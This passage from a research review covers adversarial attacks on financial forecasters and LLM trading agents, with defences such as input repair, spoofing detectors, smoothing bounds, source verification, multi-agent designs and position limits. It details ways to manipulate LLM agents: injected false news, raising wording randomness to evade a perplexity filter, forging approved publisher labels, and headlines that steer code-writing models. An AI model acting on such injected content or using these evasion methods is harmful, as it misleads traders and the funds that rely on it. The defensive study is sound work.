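In one comparison, the best version of the detector found 96.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.2% of normal inputs. If only one input in 1,000 were altered, 100,000 inputs would produce about 96 correct alarms and 2,200 false ones, so only 4% of the alarms would be real. A model that forecasts one share every minute of a US trading day makes 390 forecasts, which would produce eight or nine false alarms a day at the same false-alarm rate. Many would probably come during violent price moves, when real data look most unusual, so a fund that stopped trading at every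 alarm would miss some of its best opportunities.

### Repairing a suspicious input

Power-grid operators need a forecast even when their data look wrong, so *Detect, Repair and Audit* tries to repair rejected inputs. A wavelet transform separates each series into a slow trend and several layers of rapid detail. The method shrinks the detail, on the assumption that much of it comes from the attacker, and then recombines the series. It bases the amount of shrinkage on the most similar clean period in the same customer's history. If no period is similar enough, it instead uses a simple forecast that assumes no change.

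Detection and repair together took 8 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at most. That is fast enough for a power grid and for a model that forecasts minutes ahead, but too slow for the fastest trading.

| Conditions | Rejected inputs repaired | Reduction in input error | Repairs that made the forecast worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal season | 94.2% | 61.8% | 2.1% |
| Change of season | 72.6% | 42.8% | 8.4% |
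| Rare events | 55.1% | 29.4% | 9.7% |

Repaired data can still be poor even when the repair reduces the error. The error measure divides the squared distance from the clean series by that series' own variation, so a flat line at the clean average would score 1. After repair, the average score was above 1 for every combination of dataset and attack. It was between 1.6 and 1.9 on two of the datasets. On the third, it fell from about 519,000 to 204,000 under one attack, which is still far too high for the repaired data to be useful. A few nearly constant series may have inflated these averages.

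Altered inputs are likely to be harder to repair in a market than in electricity forecasting. Electricity use follows daily and seasonal patterns, so a similar clean period usually exists, but traders tend to remove price patterns that repeat so reliably. A real, sudden fall in price is also rare and contains many rapid changes, so a repair program might smooth it away when the fund most needs to see it.

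### Spotting spoofing in order flow

Exchanges and regulators look for manipulation in the orders themselves. Tao, Day and colleagues (2020), in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading*, give several reasons this is difficult. The amount of data is enormous, and an exchange usually sees which broker sent an order but not which customer. A spoofer can spread orders over several brokers and exchanges. There are few confirmed cases to learn from, and honest traders routinely cancel orders too.

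Their method uses the balance between buyers and sellers. Let $B$ be the shares in buy orders and $A$ the shares in sell orders, with each price level weighted by its influence on the price. The imbalance is

$$i=\frac{B}{B+A}.$$

Suppose both totals are 1,000, so $i$ is 0.5. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply adds false sell orders with a weighted size of 1,000, which lowers $i$ to 0.33, a sign that the price will fall. The spoofer then buys with a market order and cancels the false orders, and $i$ returns to 0.5.

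To detect spoofing, Tao and colleagues examine the order book around each market order. They use the imbalance after the order to check whether the imbalance before it was closer to its usual value or to the value a spoofer would have created. They calibrated the method on Canadian market data. It assumes a single spoofer who trades in the same order book, so it might miss someone who profits through options or on another exchange. It would probably also miss the precomputed order sequences of Goldblum and colleagues, because their attacker neither cancels orders nor makes a separate trade.

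Kularatnam and Stathaki (2024), in *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks*, trained a neural network on sequences of ten order-book snapshots from five US-traded securities. The spoofing labels came from an algorithm rather than from a court or an expert. The network's F1 score was 80 out of 100 at distinguishing false buying from false selling. In a second test, which included ordinary sequences and is much closer to what a regulator needs, the score fell to 46, although 86% of the answers were still correct. Most sequences were probably ordinary, so a network could be right most of the time and still miss much of the spoofing.

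The researchers suggest using such a network only to select suspicious sequences for an expert, then ranking new sequences by their similarity to those the expert has confirmed. This could make investigations more efficient, but it wouldn't protect a forecasting model that trades within seconds, because the clearest sign of spoofing is the cancellation of the false orders, which comes after the model has processed them.

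### Provable bounds

Detectors and adversarial training may fail against an attack that nobody has tried, but a provable bound covers every perturbation up to a given size. For the linear forecaster with weights 2, 1 and −3, a perturbation can change the score by at most its Euclidean length times the length of the weight vector, $\sqrt{4+1+9}\approx 3.74$. The score was 0.09, so no perturbation shorter than 0.09 / 3.74 ≈ 0.024 can reverse the forecast.

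*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* applies the same reasoning to a simplified state-space model without nonlinear layers. The forecasts are $y=Hu$, where $u$ is the list of past values and the matrix $H$ depends on the model's parameters. A perturbation of length 1 can change the forecasts by at most the largest singular value of $H$, which is the greatest factor by which $H$ can stretch any input.

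Such a model is fragile when its internal numbers grow at each step, because errors grow with them. With 5% growth per step, an error from 84 steps ago is about 60 times larger by the time of the forecast, whereas with 5% shrinkage only about 1% of it remains. Developers have reason to check for this growth, since some of the small models that the researchers trained on a noisy wave had growth rates of 4% to 6%. The exact bound does not cover the full forecaster.

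Randomised smoothing works with any model. The program adds random noise to the input many times, makes a forecast from each noisy copy, and averages the results. Two similar inputs produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so their averages can't differ much. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, prove a bound for models that forecast $d$ related series together. If $G(r)$ is the probability that the forecasts are all below chosen levels $r$, and $G_\delta(r)$ is the same probability after the attack, then

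$$\big|G(r)-G_\delta(r)\big|\le\frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\| ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise and $\|\delta\|$ is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

The bound guarantees little at the scale of market prices. Suppose a model reads 25 one-minute prices of a $100 share and an attacker changes each by 2 cents. The perturbation has length $2\sqrt{25}=10$ cents. Guaranteeing that the probability of a rise changes by no more than 0.1 would require noise of about $1 per price. Even the tightest bound of this kind would require about 40 cents. Either amount would obscure the movements of a few cents that a short-term model relies on.

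Smoothing can help in practice even when it provides no provable guarantee. Liu and colleagues compared it with adversarial training on a network that forecasts ten series. The attacker targeted the forecast for one series but could alter only the others, much as someone might distort the forecast for one share through the prices of related ones. The attacker could change each value by up to half of the largest recent value, which is far more than a market attacker could hide. The table gives the forecasting error when the attacker could alter all the other series.

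| Data | Attack | No defence | Smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | No | 0.228 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| Road traffic | Yes | 0.464 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Electricity | No | 0.285 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| Electricity | Yes | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Wikipedia page views | No | 0.165 | 0.080 | 0.233 |
| Wikipedia page views | Yes | 0.628 | 0.445 | 0.219 |

Adversarial training gave the lowest error under this attack on all three datasets, though the difference on electricity is small compared with the variation in the results. Adversarial training also made ordinary forecasts of page views clearly worse. The smoothed models had also been trained on noisy data, and training on noisy data without smoothing gave nearly the same errors, so smoothing itself seems to have added little. The bound doesn't strictly apply to these tests because the proof assumes noise of constant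 size, and the tests used noise proportional to each value.

*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* had already used smoothing for single series, and it also considers another kind of robustness, suited to a live feed. If one false price arrives on Wednesday, the forecast for Friday should stay close to the one made on Tuesday. A trader might find this more useful than resistance to changes across a whole window, but a model with this property will also react slowly to real news.

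### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An attacker who knows about a detector can include it in the search. If $D$ is the detector's suspicion score and $y_t$ the forecast the attacker wants, the attacker minimises

$$J(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y_t)+\lambda\,D(x+\delta),$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on staying hidden. Nehemya and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner that got past ten detection methods, and they acknowledge that it was unrealistic not to let their own attacker adapt. The detector in *Detect, Repair and Audit* also faced only fixed attacks, even though the paper's threat model assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works.

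*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* comes closer to a fair test, because its attacker knows the forecaster, the detector and the alarm threshold. But neither that paper nor Liu and colleagues used financial data. Defences tested on real market data, such as the retrained models and the spoofing detectors, have not been tested against an attacker who responds to them. Zeng and colleagues found the same gap across financial AI, where researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks.

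The clearest evidence on how attackers in trading adapt to detectors comes from Wang and Wellman's simulated market. There, evading retrained detectors weakened the false signal until spoofing was no longer profitable. A detector can therefore be useful even if attackers learn to evade it, as long as evading it costs them more than they gain.

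## Checking sources and limiting trades outside the model

If a false report is worded exactly like a genuine one, a filter that examines only the wording will block both or neither. To tell them apart, a fund needs information from outside the text. It also needs trading limits in case that information is missing or wrong.

### What a text filter can remove

Wang and Saxena describe a filter $D$ that outputs 1 to block a text $x$ and 0 to let it through. If everything the filter measures is equally common in false and genuine reports, then

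$$P(D(x)=1\mid\text{false})=P(D(x)=1\mid\text{genuine}).$$

If false reports look the same as genuine ones, a filter that blocks 80% of the false reports also blocks 80% of the genuine ones. Careless forgeries look different from genuine reports, so for them the two percentages need not match. The argument applies to filters that judge each report separately, from its text alone, before anyone has confirmed it, but not to filters that also use prices, other reports or proof of origin.

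Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, show how much the effect of false news articles depends on how carefully they are forged. They planted false articles in a collection of 17.4 million news articles and measured the effect on small language models that forecast the answers to 500 yes-or-no questions. The questions came from forecasting platforms and covered subjects as varied as cryptocurrency and football, so the results don't directly concern share prices.

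One of their filters used perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text. The false articles, written by a language model, had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine news. A threshold that blocked 5% of the genuine articles removed all the false ones. But the filter was detecting a writing style, which an attacker can easily change. When the researchers made the writing model choose its words more randomly, the false articles' median perplexity rose to 5.8 and the filter caught only 31% of them.

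Text cleaning works better against the look-alike letters and hidden text that Rizvani and colleagues used, because both leave traces in the file. A program can convert the letters back to Latin ones and keep only the text that a browser would display. Neither step requires judging whether the news is true, so the fund loses almost no genuine news. However, cleaning does not remove false statements written in ordinary, visible text.

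### Comparing price feeds

A trader can check for a falsified price feed by buying data from several brokers and discarding prices that don't match. Nehemya and colleagues suggest this defence but warn that an individual trader may not be able to afford the extra subscriptions. If the trader has only two feeds and they disagree, there is no way to tell from the prices alone which one is wrong. A third feed lets the software use the middle price, which an attacker who controls one feed can't push outside the range of the other two.

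Timing differences between price feeds make small changes hard to spot. Suppose a $100 share typically moves 5 cents in a minute. If its price follows a random walk, it typically moves $5\sqrt{10/60}\approx 2$ cents in ten seconds. Two accurate feeds that are ten seconds apart would therefore differ by about as much as the attack changes the price. The software can wait for matching timestamps, but the forecast then starts from older data. That delay may be acceptable for a five-minute forecast but not for trading within milliseconds.

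The comparison also fails if all the brokers buy their price data from the same compromised supplier. It can't detect spoofing, because a spoofer's orders are real and appear in every feed. Regulators are in a better position than traders because they can compare data from many brokers afterwards, without time pressure.

### Checking where a report came from

Wang and Saxena propose that an agent act on news only if the company itself has signed the claim, as in a numbered filing in EDGAR, the US securities regulator's public database. Filings are free to read, but the infrastructure for signing claims more generally does not exist yet.

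The delay can be long, because US companies usually have four business days to file a report of a major event such as a finance chief's departure, and the price has often moved by then. The agent would also ignore a journalist's genuine report of fraud, because it would have no company signature. A signature proves only who made a claim, so it doesn't protect against a company that misleads investors in its own filings.

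A publisher's name is much weaker evidence of an article's source than a signature. Lu and Zhang tested a list of approved publishers, keeping only articles from the 2,000 that appeared most often in their collection. They took forecasts on the opposite side of 50% from the one the attacker wanted and counted how many the false articles flipped. Without a defence, five false articles flipped 74% of these forecasts. The list cut this to 14% when the articles came from unknown publishers, which is about what random variation produces, and it did not make ordinary forecasts worse. But when the researchers relabelled the same articles with approved names, the articles flipped 77%. The list works only if the software verifies the publisher's identity instead of trusting a label that the attacker can write.

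Even a verified account can post a false report. Wang and Saxena replayed four hoaxes that had spread through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service. They expect that checking only the source label would have let all four through.

### Why copies of a story are not independent

A second source helps if it would probably not have reported a false event. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the two reports. The second multiplies the odds that the event is real by

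$$\frac{P(r_2\mid r_1,\text{true})}{P(r_2\mid r_1,\text{false})}.$$

Suppose each of two outlets is ten times as likely to report an arrest if it happened as if it didn't. If they check the facts separately, the two reports together multiply the odds that the arrest happened by 100. If the second outlet copies whatever the first publishes, its report adds no evidence, because it would have followed the first whether or not the arrest happened. The odds then rise only tenfold, no matter how many other outlets copy the first report.

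The system in *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* merges copies of a news story, but the merged story may still be false. The agent has to find out whether the outlets had separate evidence, which is difficult when neither names its source. Waiting for a second outlet can take minutes or hours, so the fund misses the early profit on every genuine exclusive. It also pays for more subscriptions and model calls.

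Lu and Zhang tested a method that limits the influence of each article. The model makes one forecast from each article and one without any article, and the system takes the median. With seven forecasts, an attacker has to control four to control the median. One false article flipped 18% of forecasts with the defence and 56% without it. Five false articles still flipped 52% with the defence. The method also made ordinary forecasts more accurate, so it is worth using even if no one attacks.

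Choosing articles more strictly increased the share of false ones instead of reducing it. The model rated false articles 5.8 out of 6 for relevance on average, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones. A forecaster that kept at most ten articles ended up with 4.1 false ones on average, and one that kept at most five ended up with 3.7.

Confirmation by a second source can protect a market only if most agents require it. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a false headline had no effect when every agent waited for a confirmation that never came. When the check failed for a random quarter of the 800 agents, the headline caused a crash in 80% to 100% of runs.

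### Dividing the decision among several models

Some trading systems divide the work among several language-model agents. In October 2026, Wang and Saxena compared three such designs with a single agent. In the first, a chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader. In the second, three analysts separately assess the company's finances, price indicators and market sentiment, and an aggregator combines their assessments for the trader. In the third, a debate, three analysts exchange views over two rounds and the trader receives the full record. The table gives the share of runs in which false information changed the trading action.

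| False information | Single agent | Chain | Analysts and aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concrete event | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Vague claim about sentiment | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| One-sided evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Technical indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Several sources that appear to agree | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| **All** | **75%** | **28%** | **9%** | **74%** |

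Wang and Saxena argue that the aggregator or risk evaluator compares the false claim with the other evidence and passes on a more cautious summary. In the debate, the analysts repeat the claim to one another until it looks like a consensus. The false story appeared in an intermediate agent's output in every run of all three designs, so the successful designs did not filter it out. Their traders received it in some form but didn't act on it.

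The experiment does not show which part of the design matters. A summary may omit the named source and urgent wording that led the single agent to treat the story as true. The three analysts also read the same news, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The sample is small. Each design was tested with five false texts on eight shares, with five runs of each combination. The 12% rate for a concrete event under the chain is five runs out of 40, and all five could come from one share.

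A design that rarely trades would also look safe if its decisions were compared with those of a more active agent. Wang and Saxena therefore rescored each design against its own decisions without an attack. The rates became 31% for the chain, 10% for the aggregator and 84% for the debate, so the ranking did not change. However, the aggregator and the single agent each normally traded only one of the eight shares, so this is a weak test for excessive caution. The comparison also included no genuine breaking news. The aggregator may ignore dramatic reports, true or false, in which case its 9% would partly reflect missed opportunities.

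More model calls also take time. Wang and Saxena found that TradingAgents, a popular multi-agent design, typically took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration.

### Cautious instructions and firm limits

An owner can also instruct a single agent to trade cautiously. As described earlier, this lowered the attacks' average success rate from 70% to 28% but gave no protection when the agent was about to buy. For Tesla, one of the shares it was about to buy, the rate rose from 50% to 70%, though this increase may be due to chance because the test used only ten false texts, each run three times.

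A program outside the model can enforce a limit whatever the model decides. Wang and Saxena propose one that tightens as the evidence weakens. If $B$ is the agent's buying power, $c$ is the largest share of it that any order may use, and $\tau$ is a trust score from 0 to 1, the largest order is

$$\tau\,c\,B .$$

The score depends on whether the news agrees with the price indicators, names the right company and has support from other sources. An agent with $20,000 of buying power and a $c$ of 0.8 can buy $16,000 of shares on a fully trusted report, but only $1,600 on a report with a score of 0.1. If that doubtful report is true and the share rises 5%, the agent earns $80 instead of $800.

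An attacker could publish ten false reports and trigger ten purchases of $1,600 each, so the limit has to cover the whole position based on unconfirmed news, not just each order. Wang and Saxena have not tested this limit, but they expect firms to adopt such a limit early because it needs little new infrastructure.

Firms also need a way to stop trading that does not depend on the model. Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 when its software sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. No attacker was involved; one server had started running code for a function the firm had stopped using years earlier, and nothing outside the trading program stopped the orders.

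US rules already require brokers with direct market access to block orders above preset credit or capital limits. EU rules require algorithmic traders to have a function that cancels all their unfilled orders. These rules are meant to prevent disasters like Knight's, but a $16,000 purchase based on a false story would probably be far below a broker's limits. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting procedures for AI models.

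An automatic halt on a trading agent, like the one in the simulated market described earlier, should take its prices from the exchange or broker, not from text the agent has processed. The halt cannot prevent the first bad trades, because it responds only after the price has moved.

### Recording what the agent knew

After a loss, a fund has to find out whether false information caused it and which other trades that information affected. Ren and colleagues give an invented example. On day 1, an agent reads an altered headline about an upgrade of Nvidia and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and 1,000 on day 5, and a loss on day 9 prompts a review.

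The order records show what the agent bought but not why. A reviewer also needs the headline with its source and arrival time, the time when the agent stored the belief in memory, every later decision that used that belief, and the versions of the model and its instructions. The reviewer can then rerun the day 5 decision with and without the headline. This comparison needs to be repeated because language models can make different decisions on identical inputs.

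Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record and find no study of trading agents that keeps everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Researchers most often record the agent's own explanation and least often rerun a decision on identical inputs. The explanation is the weakest evidence because it may not match what caused the trade.

Failures can be hard to diagnose even with good records. Ren and colleagues cite a test on failed runs of multi-agent systems in which the best automatic method found the responsible agent 53.5% of the time, but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Records also have to be stored where the agent can't change them, or an attacker who controls the agent could rewrite them.

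### What published designs include

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, September 2026) audited 15 academic designs for trading agents, with two experts rating each paper against a checklist. No paper described a way to halt trading without calling a model, and none of the designs recorded where news came from or required a second source. By the checklist's standards, seven designs had no protection against false information. The other eight received partial credit, six because they combine several opinions and two because they use selected or simulated inputs.

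Seven of the designs have public code, and none of it enforces a loss limit or a position limit outside the language model. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the public code contains neither. FinMem's code includes a cautious mode that the program never activates.

Two releases run code written by the model without isolating it from the owner's computer. In one of them, ContestTrade, news text reaches the same model that writes the code. A malicious headline could therefore make the model write a harmful program, as well as cause a bad trade.

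The audit covers research prototypes, not commercial products. None of the seven releases can send an order to a broker, so a firm that used one would have to build that connection and could add limits there. A paper may also not mention a control that exists. A language model did much of the code review, and its three runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. The finding that the code has no limits is better supported than the individual ratings, because a separate search for order and risk-limit code backed it up.

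### Measuring a defence

A filter that blocks all news stops every false report, so the attack success rate alone is a poor measure of a defence. Wang and Saxena recommend comparing attack success rates when each defence blocks the same share of genuine news.

Suppose false reports change an agent's decision 60% of the time. The remaining success rate is then 60% multiplied by the share of false reports that get past the filter.

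| Filter | Genuine news blocked | False news blocked | Remaining attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Filter A, strict setting | 30% | 90% | 6% |
| Filter A, looser setting | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| Filter B | 5% | 60% | 24% |

Filter A looks best at its strict setting, but it blocks nearly a third of genuine news. When both filters block 5% of genuine news, filter B leaves about half as many successful attacks as filter A. At that rate, an agent that reads 240 genuine headlines a day would still lose 12 of them. If those 12 are mostly breaking news, losing them could do much more harm than losing 12 typical headlines, so the test needs genuine reports that are as dramatic as the false ones.

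The multiplication assumes one false report per decision. In Lu and Zhang's test of the perplexity filter, the attacker published five articles per question. Articles with more random wording flipped 75% of forecasts without the filter, and 69% of those articles got past it. Multiplying the two rates predicts that 52% of forecasts would flip with the filter on, but 67% did. On average, three or four of the five articles got through, and three were enough to flip 70% of forecasts in a separate test. A defence therefore has to handle an attacker who repeats the story and changes its style, while still rejecting no more than 5% of genuine news.

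Evaluating position limits requires a measure besides the attack's success rate. If a limit reduces a forced purchase from $16,000 to $1,600, the attack has still changed the agent's decision, so the success rate stays at 60% even though the attacker now controls only a tenth as much money.
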